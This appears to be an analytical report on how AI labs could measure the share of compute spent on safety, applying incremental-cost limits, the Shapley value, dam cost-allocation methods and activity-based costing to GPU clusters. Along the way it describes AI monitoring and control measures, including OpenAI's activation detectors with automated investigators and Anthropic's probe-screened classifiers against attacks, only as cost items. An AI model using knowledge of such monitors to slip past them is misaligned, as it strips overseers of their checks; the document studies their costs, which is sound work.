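| First-generation classifiers (Anthropic) | Running the model without them | 23.7% |
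| Newer classifiers (Anthropic) | Running Claude Opus 4.0 on its usual traffic without them | About 1% |

The percentages have different bases, so nobody can add them up or rank the measures by them.

In OpenAI's system, small detectors first inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI requires the system whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at tasks). After deciding on August 7, 2026 that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

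The 20 percent applies only to the inference in this work, the compute that models use to produce their attempts and answers, and not to the compute for adjusting weights. OpenAI added that the cost varies substantially between workloads. The figure also leaves out other costs of the same safety effort. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and it wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays". To calculate the full incremental cost, a lab would have to estimate the cost of those delays, including any idle chips.

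O'Brien and colleagues came closer than most to measuring both sides of the comparison. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text without documents about dual-use biology (knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon). They flagged suspicious documents with a keyword list, and in the fuller version of the filter they used a small language model to select which of these to remove. The filtered models performed much worse on the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

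The fuller filter used 2.62 × 10^20 operations, or 0.83 percent of the 3.14 × 10^22 used for training. A version that used only keywords for the main body of training text came to 0.61 percent. The increment is much larger in GPU-hours. Filtering occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which added about 18 percent to the roughly 15,632 GPU-hours needed to train one model. Even if all the filter's operations took place in those 2,880 GPU-hours, each chip averaged only about 25 trillion operations per second, compared with 558 trillion during training. One likely reason is that the keyword search ran on ordinary processors, whose operations the researchers did not count. A lab that counts reserved chip time would report roughly twenty times as much overhead for the same filter as a lab that counts operations.

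About 70 percent of the filter's operations went into building it, mostly by having a larger model write and label example documents. A lab that filtered the same text again for a second model would not need to repeat that work, so the second increment would be about 0.25 percent. The percentage also falls as models grow, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model. With the same text and a model ten times as large, the increment would fall from 0.83 percent to about 0.08 percent.

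The result also depends on the researchers' decision to train the filtered models on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, repeating some text to replace what they had removed. If they had trained on less text instead, the filtered run would have been shorter, and the incremental cost in FLOP might have been negative.

Classifiers for finished models have become much cheaper. In earlier Anthropic research, using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to check the conversations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25 percent to the cost of inference. A newer system saves compute by reusing calculations that the main model has already made. A simple detector, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity in every conversation, and only suspicious conversations go to a more expensive classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on this system, reports a 40-fold reduction in cost compared with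 a classifier that reads every exchange in full.

The 23.7 percent and roughly 1 percent figures are only partly comparable, because the newer one is for Claude Opus 4.0, and a checker of fixed size uses a smaller percentage of a larger model's compute. Still, Anthropic reports that the newer system also resisted attacks better than any other approach it had tested. A lab that made this change would report less safety compute while giving more protection. Incremental cost measures what a lab spends on safety, so a drop in it can result from either better engineering or neglect.

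Some incremental costs of safety never appear as a separate job. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more inference compute. If a lab chose the smaller model for that reason, the extra compute would be an incremental cost of safety, but the scheduler's log would show it as ordinary inference.

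All these percentages measure the cost of doing a given piece of work more safely. Panzar argued that a postal service can calculate the added cost of a feature such as daily delivery, and that this cost may matter for decisions, but that it does not establish whether one class of mail is subsidising another. Likewise, OpenAI can use the 20 percent figure to decide how closely to monitor its models, but the figure becomes part of a safety share only if someone counts monitoring as safety work rather than as a normal cost of running a powerful model.

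### The run that nobody performs

O'Brien and colleagues could train models both with and without their filter because the models were small. A $476,000 compute contract covered all the pretraining for the project. A comparison for the example run would cost $54 million, and the lab has no other reason to pay for it.

The lab's records cannot replace the missing run. Panzar warned that accounts contain past spending at past levels of service and cannot by themselves give the cost of a different level. An analyst also needs what Panzar called an operating plan, a stable set of procedures that determines which resources any workload would require. The Postal Service has such procedures, so Pearsall, Cigno and Bzhilyanskaya (2020) could apply Faulhaber's complete test to its prices for the 2018 fiscal year. The plan need not be efficient. If a lab wastes compute in its safety training, that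 waste is part of the incremental cost of safety at that lab.

Training methods at an AI lab change much faster than mail sorting does. A procedure that applied to the last model may not apply to the next one, so the lab's past runs may be a poor guide to what the example run would have cost without safety work.

A second approach is to estimate the missing costs from the combinations that did occur. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii, 2017) discusses a phone whose apps share the battery. If two apps request the phone's location at almost the same moment, the phone needs to switch on its location sensor only once. The phone can record how much power various combinations of apps used, but the cost of a combination that never ran is unknown. Balkanski and colleagues showed that an algorithm can use a sample of combinations to find shares that probably respect the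 upper limits for new combinations too, provided that the core is not empty and the new combinations come from the same source as the sample.

A lab could collect such a sample by running many small experiments with different mixtures of safety and capability data. The guarantee would then cover further small experiments, but not a 30-million-hour run, which is a different kind of case from those in the sample.

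Estimation errors also affect the lower limit more than the upper limit, because the lower limit is a small difference between two large numbers. If the lab's estimate of 27 million hours for a capability-only run is off by up to 5 percent either way, the incremental cost of safety could be between 1.65 million and 4.35 million hours. The same error in the estimate for a safety-only run moves the upper limit only between 11.4 million and 12.6 million. An equal split would fail in all these cases, so a rough estimate is enough to reject it, but a lab that reported the 3 million hours as its safety compute would need a much more accurate estimate.

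The imagined run must also produce an equally capable model. If the safety data made the model worse at coding and the lab trained for longer to make up the loss, those extra hours are part of the incremental cost of safety. A comparison that removed the safety data but kept the rest of the schedule would leave them out.

### What a safety-only run would need

A safety-only run takes 12 million hours only if the lab already has a base model to train. A group that cared only about safety and started from nothing would have to make one. Suppose that pretraining the base model took 25 million of the lab's 40 million hours of capability-only work. The total to divide is then 25 + 30 = 55 million hours. Capability alone would have needed 25 + 27 = 52 million, so the lower limit for safety is still 3 million. Safety alone would have needed 25 + 12 = 37 million, so its upper limit rises from 12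 million to 37 million hours.

The upper limit can rise further because some safety research needs a very capable model, for instance to find out whether a model that writes excellent code will hide its mistakes from reviewers. If that research needs the finished model, the stand-alone cost of safety is the whole 55 million hours, and a lab could charge the entire model to safety without exceeding the limit.

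The definition of stand-alone cost offers the best reply to such a charge. Young defines it as the least cost of serving a purpose by the most efficient means available, and in his example of Swedish towns that share a water system, each town may also buy water from outside. A safety group could likewise avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues cite research showing that such models tend to be only six to twelve months behind closed ones. If a model of that age is good enough for the research, the upper limit returns to about 12 million hours, but it stays higher if the research concerns dangers that appear only in the newest models. A lab that claims a higher limit should therefore have to name the research that an open-weight model could not support.

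Anthropic's probe is an extreme case of the same problem. It adds almost nothing to the cost of a model that is already running, because it reads calculations that the model makes anyway. On its own, the probe would require running the whole model just to produce those calculations. Its lower limit is therefore close to zero and its upper limit is slightly more than the entire cost of inference, so almost any charge is acceptable.

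### Which purpose comes first

The incremental cost of a purpose depends on what we assume the lab is already doing. In Sidak's comparison, a publisher can add one more book cheaply, while a car manufacturer would need to buy or build almost everything to publish one. Faulhaber's tests address this by treating each product as if it were the last one the company added.

In the example run, safety accounts for 3 million hours if capability comes first and 12 million if safety comes first. These are the lower and upper limits. A company that set out to sell a coding model and later added safety training can argue for 3 million. A company founded to study safe models that later added coding to pay for the research can argue for 12 million. Both could have run the same job on the same data, so it is hard to see why the order in which they adopted their purposes should change how much of the run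 was safety work.

Charging each purpose only its incremental cost, as if it were added last, avoids having to put the purposes in order but leaves the 9 million joint hours unassigned. Formulas such as the Shapley value divide those hours by setting each purpose's share at a single point between its incremental and stand-alone costs.

The incremental cost of each safety measure also depends on the order in which the measures are added. Before building its newer system, Anthropic tried a classifier that read both sides of each conversation. It cut successful attacks by more than half but increased compute by 50 percent. Screening conversations first with a method that used less compute sharply reduced that increase. If a lab already has the classifier, adding the screen reduces total compute, so the screen's incremental cost is negative. If the screen is there first, it adds a little compute,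 and the classifier then adds far less than it would have alone. Listing a separate increment for each measure would therefore be misleading, but the increment for the group is well defined as the compute the lab would save by removing all of them.

### What outsiders can estimate

Outsiders can check how much compute a published method uses better than they can check a company's total. O'Brien and colleagues released their code, data and models, so another group can run the filter and count the compute hours. To work out how much compute a particular developer uses for filtering, that group would also need to know how much text the developer filters and how often it rebuilds the filter.

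OpenAI's monitoring figure needs one more number before it can become a share of compute. Let u be the monitored inference as a fraction of all the compute that OpenAI would use without monitoring. Monitoring's share of the new total is then:

0.2u ÷ (1 + 0.2u)

If u is 10 percent, the share is about 2 percent, and if u is 50 percent, it is about 9 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI did not say how much of its compute it monitors, but an outsider can still calculate a ceiling. If OpenAI monitored everything, the share would be 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17 percent, assuming 20 percent is a fair average. The true share must be lower, because training uses a lot of compute and is not inference.

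The safety share also depends on which compute the total includes. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the monitoring cost reflects internal research and that the company will not pass it on to customers, so it belongs in a safety share of R&D compute. Classifiers that check customers' conversations are part of the cost of serving customers. The example lab's 100 million GPU-hours exclude compute for serving customers, so even a 23.7 percent overhead on that compute would not change the lab's safety share.

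For a mixed post-training run, outsiders have a better chance of estimating the upper limit than the lower one. They could give an open-weight model of similar size the kind of safety training the lab describes and count the GPU-hours, though they would have to guess at the lab's data and standards. The lower limit depends on how the lab would have trained the same model without safety work, and only the lab has the recipe and the relevant small experiments. For others to check a claimed incremental cost, the lab would have to publish the length of the full run, the results of its small runs with and without safety data, and the method it used to scale those results up.

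## Formulas that choose one figure between the limits

A lab that wants to publish a single figure for safety's share of the example run has to choose one between the limits of 3 million and 12 million GPU-hours. Two well-known formulas, the Shapley value and a method that engineers developed for dams, give safety 7.5 million hours. Dividing the run in proportion to stand-alone costs gives safety 9.2 million.

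### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953 as a general solution for games with many players. In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (1984), Shubik recalls proposing in 1962 that firms could treat Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions and use them to assign costs to their divisions.

If purposes are added to the run one at a time, each can be charged for the hours it adds to the total. A purpose's Shapley value is the average of its charges over every possible order, with each order counted equally. Safety is charged 12 million hours if it is added first and 3 million if it is added after capability, so its Shapley value is (12 + 3) ÷ 2 = 7.5 million hours, or $15 million. Capability's is (27 + 18) ÷ 2 = 22.5 million hours. The two values add up to 30 million hours because the charges in each order cover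 the full cost.

For any number of purposes n, the formula is:

Charge to purpose i = sum over S of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [C(S and i) − C(S)]

Here S is any group of purposes that leaves out i, including the empty group, and s is the number of purposes in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the purposes in S come before i. With three purposes, the fraction is one third when i comes first, one third when i comes last, and one sixth for each of the two ways i can come second.

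Averaging over imaginary orders may look like an odd way to divide a real bill. The formula's main support comes from four axioms, which Balkanski and colleagues state as follows:

- Balance: the charges add up to the total cost.
- Symmetry: two purposes that always add the same amount to the cost pay the same.
- Zero element: a purpose that never adds any cost pays nothing.
- Additivity: if a cost has two parts, each purpose's charge for the whole is the sum of its charges for the parts.

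Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies all four axioms. In the example run, the zero-element axiom means that safety's share includes none of the 18 million hours that only capability needs, and capability's share includes none of the 3 million that only safety needs. Symmetry splits the 9 million joint hours equally. Additivity means these parts can be summed, so safety's share is 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 million hours.

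### The Tennessee Valley method

The Tennessee Valley Authority needed a formula for dividing the cost of its dams long before Shapley's work, and the choice had practical consequences. The Committee on Price Determination's *Allocation of Costs Among Products* (1943) mentions a public debate over which costs the Authority should use to set its power rates.

In 1938 the Authority said it had relied on judgment, not on any one formula. Young reports that Ransmeier compared this to a "trance method" of valuation. According to Ransmeier, the Authority had in fact used a formula and then rounded the results. The formula was a variant of a proposal by Martin Glaeser, an economist at the University of Wisconsin. Engineers later refined it into the separable costs remaining benefits method, which became the main textbook method for multipurpose reservoirs. Japanese planners used it too, for example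 on the Sameura Dam, built between 1963 and 1970.

The method has three steps:

1. Charge each purpose its separable cost, which is another name for its incremental cost.
2. Subtract that amount from the purpose's stand-alone cost, or from the benefit it provides if that is smaller. The difference is its remaining benefit.
3. Divide the rest of the bill in proportion to the remaining benefits.

In the example run, the separable costs are 3 million hours for safety and 18 million for capability, which leaves 9 million to divide. Safety's remaining benefit is 12 − 3 = 9 million and capability's is 27 − 18 = 9 million, so each is assigned another 4.5 million. Safety's total is again 7.5 million.

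If there are two purposes and each is worth at least its stand-alone cost, their remaining benefits are equal. Each equals C(safety) + C(capability) − C(both), the compute saved by combining the runs. The method therefore splits the joint part in half, as the Shapley value does.

The results differ if one purpose is worth less than its stand-alone cost. Suppose the lab would have done a separate safety run only if it took 6 million hours or less. Safety's remaining benefit would then be 3 million, and its charge would be 3 + 9 × 3/12 = 5.25 million. A lab that valued safety less would report less safety compute for the same run. Outsiders would find it hard to check how much the lab values safety, and Young warns that benefit figures are often conjectural and open to manipulation.

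When there are more than two purposes, the method can also lower the charge for one of them as the total cost rises. Young added a $3 million overrun to a version of the dam figures with a total cost of $515 million. The charges for navigation and flood control rose, but the charge for power fell by $169,000. With two purposes, both formulas split an overrun equally. If failed jobs had stretched the example run to 33 million hours, safety's share would have risen to 9 million hours, and half of the wasted time would have counted as safety work.

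With more than two purposes, either formula can break the limits for groups. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1980), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, tested both on a shared water system in southern Sweden. Three neighbouring groups of towns could have supplied themselves together for 27.26 million kronor. They would have paid 29.80 million under the dam method and 27.69 million under the Shapley value, even though other divisions would have satisfied every limit.

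### In proportion to stand-alone cost

Another approach is to divide the run in proportion to what each purpose would have cost alone. Safety's charge is 30 × 12 ÷ (12 + 27), or about 9.2 million hours, and capability's is about 20.8 million. The accounting scholar Moriarity defended a rule of this kind in 1975, as Biddle and Steinberg explain in Young's volume. Moriarity argued that nobody pays more than the next best alternative would cost and that everyone shares in the savings.

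Dividing the cost in proportion to stand-alone costs gives each purpose the same discount, 23 percent. Under the Shapley value, each saves 4.5 million hours, a discount of 37.5 percent for safety and about 17 percent for capability. Both rules treat the two purposes equally, one in percentage saved and the other in hours saved, and the cost data do not show which kind of equality matters.

Proportional division violates additivity, a technical weakness that makes the split depend on how the lab itemizes the run. Suppose the lab records the example run as two items, one for the 9 million hours that either purpose needs and one for the other 21 million. Each purpose would need all of the first item, so the rule splits it equally and assigns 4.5 million hours to safety. It assigns safety 3 million hours of the second item, for a total of 7.5 million. If the lab records the run as a single item,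 the same rule assigns safety 9.2 million.

The choice among formulas mattered less for the dams. Applied to the original dam costs, the formulas give these charges, in millions of dollars, assuming that each purpose was worth its stand-alone cost:

| Purpose | Shapley value | Dam method | Proportional to stand-alone cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 117.8 | 117.5 | 121.7 |
| Flood control | 100.8 | 99.2 | 104.8 |
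| Power | 194.0 | 196.0 | 186.1 |

The highest charge for each purpose is only 3 to 6 percent above the lowest. But in the example run, safety's highest charge is 23 percent above its lowest, because safety's stand-alone cost is much smaller than capability's.

### Listing the purposes differently

So far the lab has listed two purposes, capability and safety, but it could just as well list coding, chat and safety. Suppose a run for coding alone or for chat alone would take 20 million hours, a run for both would take 27 million, and a run for safety and either one would take 23 million. The full run still takes 30 million, and a safety-only run still takes 12 million.

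Safety is now charged for 12 million hours if it joins first, which happens in a third of the orders, and for 3 million otherwise. Its Shapley value is 12 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 6 million hours. That is 1.5 million hours, or $3 million, less than before, even though the lab trained the same model on the same data for the same number of hours.

Safety's charge falls because symmetry divides the 9 million joint hours equally among the listed purposes, so safety's share of them drops from half to a third. If the lab listed k kinds of capability, each of which needed all the joint hours, safety's charge would be 3 + 9 ÷ (k + 1) million hours. With ten kinds, it would be about 3.8 million, close to the lower limit.

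A lab that wanted a larger figure could divide safety instead, for example into training in refusals and training in honesty. Suppose that each would take 11 million hours alone, that adding either one to the capability run would take 2 million, and that adding both would take 3 million. Safety's total charge then depends on the list as follows, in millions of GPU-hours:

| Purposes listed | Shapley value | Dam method | Proportional to stand-alone cost |
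|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, safety | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Coding, chat, safety | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Capability, refusals, honesty | 9.0 | 8.9 | 13.5 |

The 13.5 million is more than the 12 million that all the safety training would have needed by itself. Proportional division always stays within the limits when there are two purposes, but here it exceeds the upper limit for safety as a group.

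The same difficulty arises with ordinary bills. Young describes a mathematician on a lecture tour of New York, Boston and Chicago whose three sponsors must share a fare of $540. If the mathematician gives three lectures in Boston, two in New York and one in Chicago, the fare could be divided among the sponsors or among the lectures. With Young's fares, the Shapley value charges Boston $105 if the fare is divided among the sponsors and $123 if it is divided among the lectures. Young says the choice depends on the context.

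One remedy is for the lab to divide the cost first between safety and capability, and then within each part if anyone needs the detail. Safety's total would then stay at 7.5 million however many kinds of capability the lab listed. In the Swedish study, Young and colleagues grouped 18 municipalities into six units, partly because treating them separately would have required cost estimates for 262,143 combinations. They warned that dividing the cost among groups and then within them might give a different result from dividing it directly among the municipalities.

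Using stages makes the figure more stable, but someone still has to choose the top-level purposes. A product manager could object that coding and chat have different customers and budgets, so safety should count as one of three purposes instead of one of two. For a published safety share, the two-part list is easier to defend because readers want to compare safety with everything else. A lab that uses the two-part list should keep it from one report to the next.

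### What the axioms settle

Callen used axioms to defend the Shapley value against Thomas's charge of arbitrariness. The reply to Callen is that the choice of axioms and cost objects is itself arbitrary.

Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, report several sets of axioms that each lead to the Shapley value. One set replaces additivity with the condition that a participant's charge must not fall if the cost it adds to each group stays the same or rises. Getting the same formula from different sets of axioms is some evidence in its favour.

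But other reasonable axioms lead to other methods, such as the nucleolus, which sets the charges so that the group with the smallest saving saves as much as possible. It is the only method that satisfies two conditions: changing the units or adding costs that plainly belong to one participant doesn't affect how the rest is divided, and any subgroup that divides its combined charge again by the same method gets the same result. Like the Shapley value, the nucleolus gives safety 7.5 million hours when the participants are capability and safety. When they are coding, chat and safety, it gives safety 7.3 million, compared with the Shapley value's 6 million.

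A lab also cannot adopt every attractive axiom at once. Young proved that, with five or more participants, no method can both stay within the limits whenever that is possible and guarantee that a rise in one group's cost never lowers the charge to a member of that group. Tijs and Driessen compare choosing a method to choosing a statistical test, where the user has to decide which properties matter most.

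Symmetry is the most doubtful axiom for calculating safety's share, because it splits the joint hours equally even if the lab would have trained the model for its customers anyway. If the calculation also included 25 million hours of pretraining, and a safety-only project would have needed its own base model, the Shapley value would assign safety half of those hours too, raising its share from 7.5 million to 20 million hours. That figure would be absurd as a measure of the extra compute the lab used because of safety, which is still 3 million hours.

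The axioms are still useful because they show that proportional division depends on how the lab records its costs, and critics can use them to identify exactly which assumption to dispute. But they apply only after someone has chosen the list of purposes and the costs to divide. In the example run, changing only the list moves the Shapley value from 6 million to 9 million hours, a third of the distance between the limits. When a developer chooses its own list, the reply to Callen is therefore the stronger argument.

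### Shared cloud resources

Computer scientists use these formulas where the cost objects are easier to identify. *How to Price Shared Optimizations in the Cloud* (Upadhyaya, Balazinska and Suciu, 2012) considers customers who query the same data and could all benefit from an index that speeds up their searches. Each customer bids the most they would pay. The system divides the cost of the index equally, drops anyone who bid less than that share, and repeats the division among the rest. If an index costs $100 and the bids are $60, $55, $30 and $10, the share rises from $25 to $33 and then to $50 as the two lowest bidders are dropped, and the remaining two pay $50 each.

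Equal shares are the Shapley value here because each customer needs the whole index. The method recovers the full cost, and no customer can gain by bidding falsely, but it sometimes rejects an index worth building. Upadhyaya and colleagues also had to guard against customers who pretend to be several people, which is a version of the relisting problem.

A server running a language model usually answers many customers' requests together in a batch. *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving* (2026) takes the Shapley value as the standard for dividing the batch's energy use among the requests. Calculating it requires knowing the energy use of smaller batches that the server never ran, so the researchers replay the requests in different combinations and measure the energy used.

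*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) reports that splitting the energy by tokens gives a result far from the Shapley value. Each computation step uses some energy that all the requests share, mostly to read the model's weights, and some that each request adds, so the researchers can calculate the Shapley value from a single run without measuring every combination of requests. The example run also has a shared part and separate parts, but its operators cannot meter them directly.

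## Activity-based costing of a GPU cluster

A lab can meter most of what a cluster provides, including chip time, network traffic and storage, so it needs a formula such as the Shapley value only for the costs it cannot meter. Accountants turn measurements like these into charges with a method called activity-based costing. The accounting scholars Cooper and Kaplan, who published *Measure Costs Right* in 1988, were among its best-known early advocates.

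The simplest alternative is a flat rate. The example lab divides its $200 million bill by 100 million GPU-hours and charges every job $2 an hour, however much storage or staff time the job uses. Activity-based costing sets a separate rate for each resource, so two jobs with the same GPU-hours can have different costs.

### From a bill to a set of rates

The method has five steps:

1. Sort the bill into cost pools, each holding the cost of one kind of resource, such as storage.
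2. List the activities that use the resource, such as keeping saved copies of models.
3. Choose a driver for each pool. A driver is an allocation key that is supposed to cause the cost, such as terabyte-months for storage.
4. Divide the cost of the pool by the amount of the driver that the resource can supply. The result is the rate.
5. Multiply each rate by each job's use, and add up the charges for all the jobs that belong to a cost object.

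Meister (2003), summarising a 1992 article by Cooper and Kaplan, gives an example. Ten clerks process purchase orders for a total of $25,000 a month, and each can handle 125 orders a month. The rate is $25,000 ÷ 1,250, or $20 an order. In a month with only 1,000 orders, the company charges $20,000 to the orders and reports the other $5,000 as unused capacity. A traditional system would charge the whole $25,000 to the orders, so each would appear to cost $25 although the work had not changed.

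Meister also describes a Hewlett-Packard division in Queensferry where production fell after a major contract was postponed. The division raised its rates so that its reports would show less unused capacity. If a lab did the same after cancelling a large training run, its reported spending on safety would rise without any additional safety work.

The fourth step therefore depends on what counts as capacity. In a textbook example, CAUL OER Collective's *Cost Accounting and Production Capacity* calculates two rates for a steelmaker's finishing machine. Dividing the machine's cost by its normal capacity gives a rate per minute about 70 percent higher than dividing by its practical capacity, which is the most it could run after reasonable time for maintenance. A lab similarly has to choose whether to count the chips it holds back as spares. If 4 percent of the example lab's chips were spares,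 leaving them out would reduce its practical capacity from 100 million GPU-hours to 96 million and raise every rate per GPU-hour by about 4 percent.

### The pools of a real cluster

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI training campus at about $8.2 billion. About two thirds of that is computing equipment, and the rest is buildings and power infrastructure.

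Chips account for about half of the price of the computing equipment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates the price of a cluster by multiplying the price of its chips by 1.64 to cover the rest of each server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. The chips are then 1 ÷ (1.64 × 1.23), or about 50 percent, of the total, and the network is about 19 percent. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the brokerage Bernstein attributes about 13 percent of all capital spending to networking. Computing equipment accounts for two thirds of capital spending, so the network is again about 19 percent of the equipment's price. Storage is 1 to 1.5 percent of capital spending.

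Chips have shorter useful lives than buildings, so the yearly costs divide differently. In its model of a 1-gigawatt data centre, Epoch AI charges about 24 percent of the price of servers and network equipment to each year, and 13 percent of the price of the facility. Both rates include the cost of capital. The model's inputs also imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year:

1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh

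The 1.14 accounts for cooling and other overhead, and the 0.71 is average utilisation. Applying these yearly rates to Van Nieuwerburgh's total and Bernstein's breakdown gives the pools' approximate sizes.

| Pool | Share of yearly cost | Possible driver |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 58% | GPU-hours reserved |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 20% | Kilowatts reserved |
| Network | 14% | Data moved between servers |
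| Electricity | 7% | Kilowatt-hours used |
| Storage | 1–2% | Terabyte-months |

The total is about $8.9 million per megawatt a year. Epoch AI's total is $8.5 million, which also covers maintenance, staff and taxes, so the shares are plausible but rough. The shares also depend on how long the computing equipment lasts, because a shorter life makes the chip and network pools larger relative to the others. Epoch AI's yearly total for the data centre rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

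The table omits support staff, whose cost depends on how much help each team needs. In *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) report that Amazon's cloud customers pay between 3 and 10 percent of their bill for support, and that the percentage falls as the bill grows. One example in SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator* has a support charge of $321,422 a month on a bill of about $6.4 million, or 5 percent.

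### $10 million or $12.5 million

The example lab divides its bill into four cost pools. Its safety-only jobs use 5 percent of the GPU-hours but different shares of the other resources.

| Pool | Cost | Safety-only share of use | Activity-based charge | Charge at the flat rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | $150m | 5% | $7.5m | $7.5m |
| Network | $25m | 2% | $0.5m | $1.25m |
| Storage | $15m | 20% | $3.0m | $0.75m |
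| Support | $10m | 15% | $1.5m | $0.5m |
| Total | $200m | | $12.5m | $10.0m |

The flat rate undercharges safety work by $2.5 million. Safety-only jobs cost $2.50 per GPU-hour and account for 6.25 percent of the bill, rather than the 5 percent they are charged at the flat rate. Storage and support costs add $3.25 million to the flat-rate charge, and network costs reduce it by $0.75 million.

These shares are invented, but real ones could look similar. A small experiment that fits on a few servers sends little data across the cluster. An interpretability team may save many copies of a model and large records of its internal activity. Support work depends more on the number of jobs than on their size. If the average safety job runs on 64 chips for ten hours, 5 million GPU-hours is about 7,800 jobs, whereas the 30-million-hour example run is a single job.

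The result depends most on the size of the storage pool. At the example lab, storage is 7.5 percent of the bill, several times the share in the estimates above. If storage cost $3 million and chips and power cost $162 million, safety-only jobs would be charged $10.7 million, close to the flat-rate figure. But storage needs vary widely between workloads. Nanos and colleagues assume about 2 terabytes per chip for a cluster that trains one large language model and about 12 for a research cluster. The research cluster works with images and video, so the comparison does not show that safety research in particular needs more storage.

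Support is the hardest pool to meter, because engineers rarely record which job they are helping with. *Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing* (Kaplan and Anderson, 2003) proposed time equations for cases like this. A lab might estimate that a job takes 5 minutes of staff time, plus 30 if it uses unusual software and another 120 if it needs more than a thousand chips. It could then calculate each team's share from the job records. Such estimates are cheaper than detailed staff surveys. Kaplan and Anderson's magazine article of the same title acknowledged that many companies had abandoned activity-based costing because it was slow to set up and expensive to maintain. A lab has an advantage over those companies, since its scheduling software already records usage for the largest pool.

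### Failures, checkpoints and reserved chips

Some of the chip time on a cluster produces nothing. When a chip fails during training, the job normally restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. Any work since that checkpoint is lost. Nanos and colleagues give formulas for the loss. If spare chips are ready, it is approximately:

GPU-hours lost = chips in the job × (time to detect the failure + half the checkpoint interval + time to restart)

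One scenario assumes a failure every 25,000 GPU-hours, detection in 15 minutes, a checkpoint every hour and a restart that takes 10 minutes. A job then loses 55 minutes per failure on average, including 30 minutes of work done since the last checkpoint. For a 64-chip job, that is about 59 GPU-hours per failure, or 0.23 percent of its chip time. With the same settings, a 4,096-chip job would lose about 3,750 GPU-hours per failure, or 15 percent of its chip time. The full formula also adds a small amount for the failed chips while they await repair.

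Bigger jobs lose a larger fraction because they contain more chips that can fail, and one failure stops every chip in the job. For a 4,096-chip training job, Nanos and colleagues calculate total losses of 6 to 21 percent, depending on the cloud provider and the recovery software. These figures come from assumptions informed by their tests and interviews, not from the logs of a particular cluster. Nebius' *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* discloses that Nebius, a cloud provider, commissioned the comparison, in which it had the lowest costs. This is a reason to be cautious about the ranking of providers, but less so about the relation between job size and losses.

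If a lab pooled all its wasted hours and divided them among jobs in proportion to GPU-hours, small safety experiments would pay for the failures of large training runs. The simplest remedy is to charge each job for all the time it occupies chips, including the time it loses. This charges a small job for the bad luck of running on a faulty chip, so a lab could instead charge every job the average loss for its size. Teams should still be charged for crashes caused by their own code.

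Nanos and colleagues report that experienced providers of large clusters keep between 2 and 6 percent of their servers as spares. Large runs benefit most from these spares, so the hours each job would lose without them are a better basis for allocating their cost than GPU-hours alone. A job on 4,096 chips that saves a checkpoint every hour loses about 2,050 GPU-hours of finished work in an average failure, and one that saves every 15 minutes loses about 510. But saving more often uses more network and storage, which raises the job's charges from those cost pools.

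Costs are harder to assign when one job interrupts another. If a large run loses a server, the scheduler may take chips from a lower-priority job, such as a safety experiment, which must restart later. Factories have the same problem when a small urgent order interrupts a long production run and workers have to set up the machine again. According to an article in the Journal of Accountancy, activity-based systems often charge that set-up to the interrupted product, although it was not a necessary cost of making that product. The article favors systems that treat such set-ups separately. By the same reasoning, a lab should charge the safety experiment's restart to the run that took its chips. Otherwise, giving safety work a lower priority would increase the lab's reported safety compute, because the extra restarts would be counted as safety work.

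Reserved chips can sit unused. Suppose a safety team reserves 1,000 chips for a day but uses them for only six hours and spends the rest waiting for people to score the model's answers. It has reserved 24,000 GPU-hours and used 6,000. Reserved time is the better driver for the chip pool, because nobody else could use those chips while the team held them. Charging for reserved time also gives the team a reason to release chips early. The better driver for electricity is the power the chips drew. Chips that no team has reserved are unused capacity, and how to price them is a separate question.

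### Old and new chips

A GPU-hour on an old chip provides less computation than one on a new chip, so an analyst needs to weight each chip type before adding the hours together. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the Nvidia H100 as its unit and weights other chips by their rated number of 8-bit operations per second. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips counts as 2.53 H100s. The documentation also lists the power each chip needs when installed, and weights based on power would be different.

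| Chip | Weight by 8-bit throughput | Weight by power |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The weights applied to GPU hours can change safety's share considerably. Suppose safety work uses a million hours on H100s and capability work uses a million hours on GB200s. Safety's share is 50 percent if the hours are unweighted, 41 percent if they are weighted by power and 28 percent if they are weighted by throughput.

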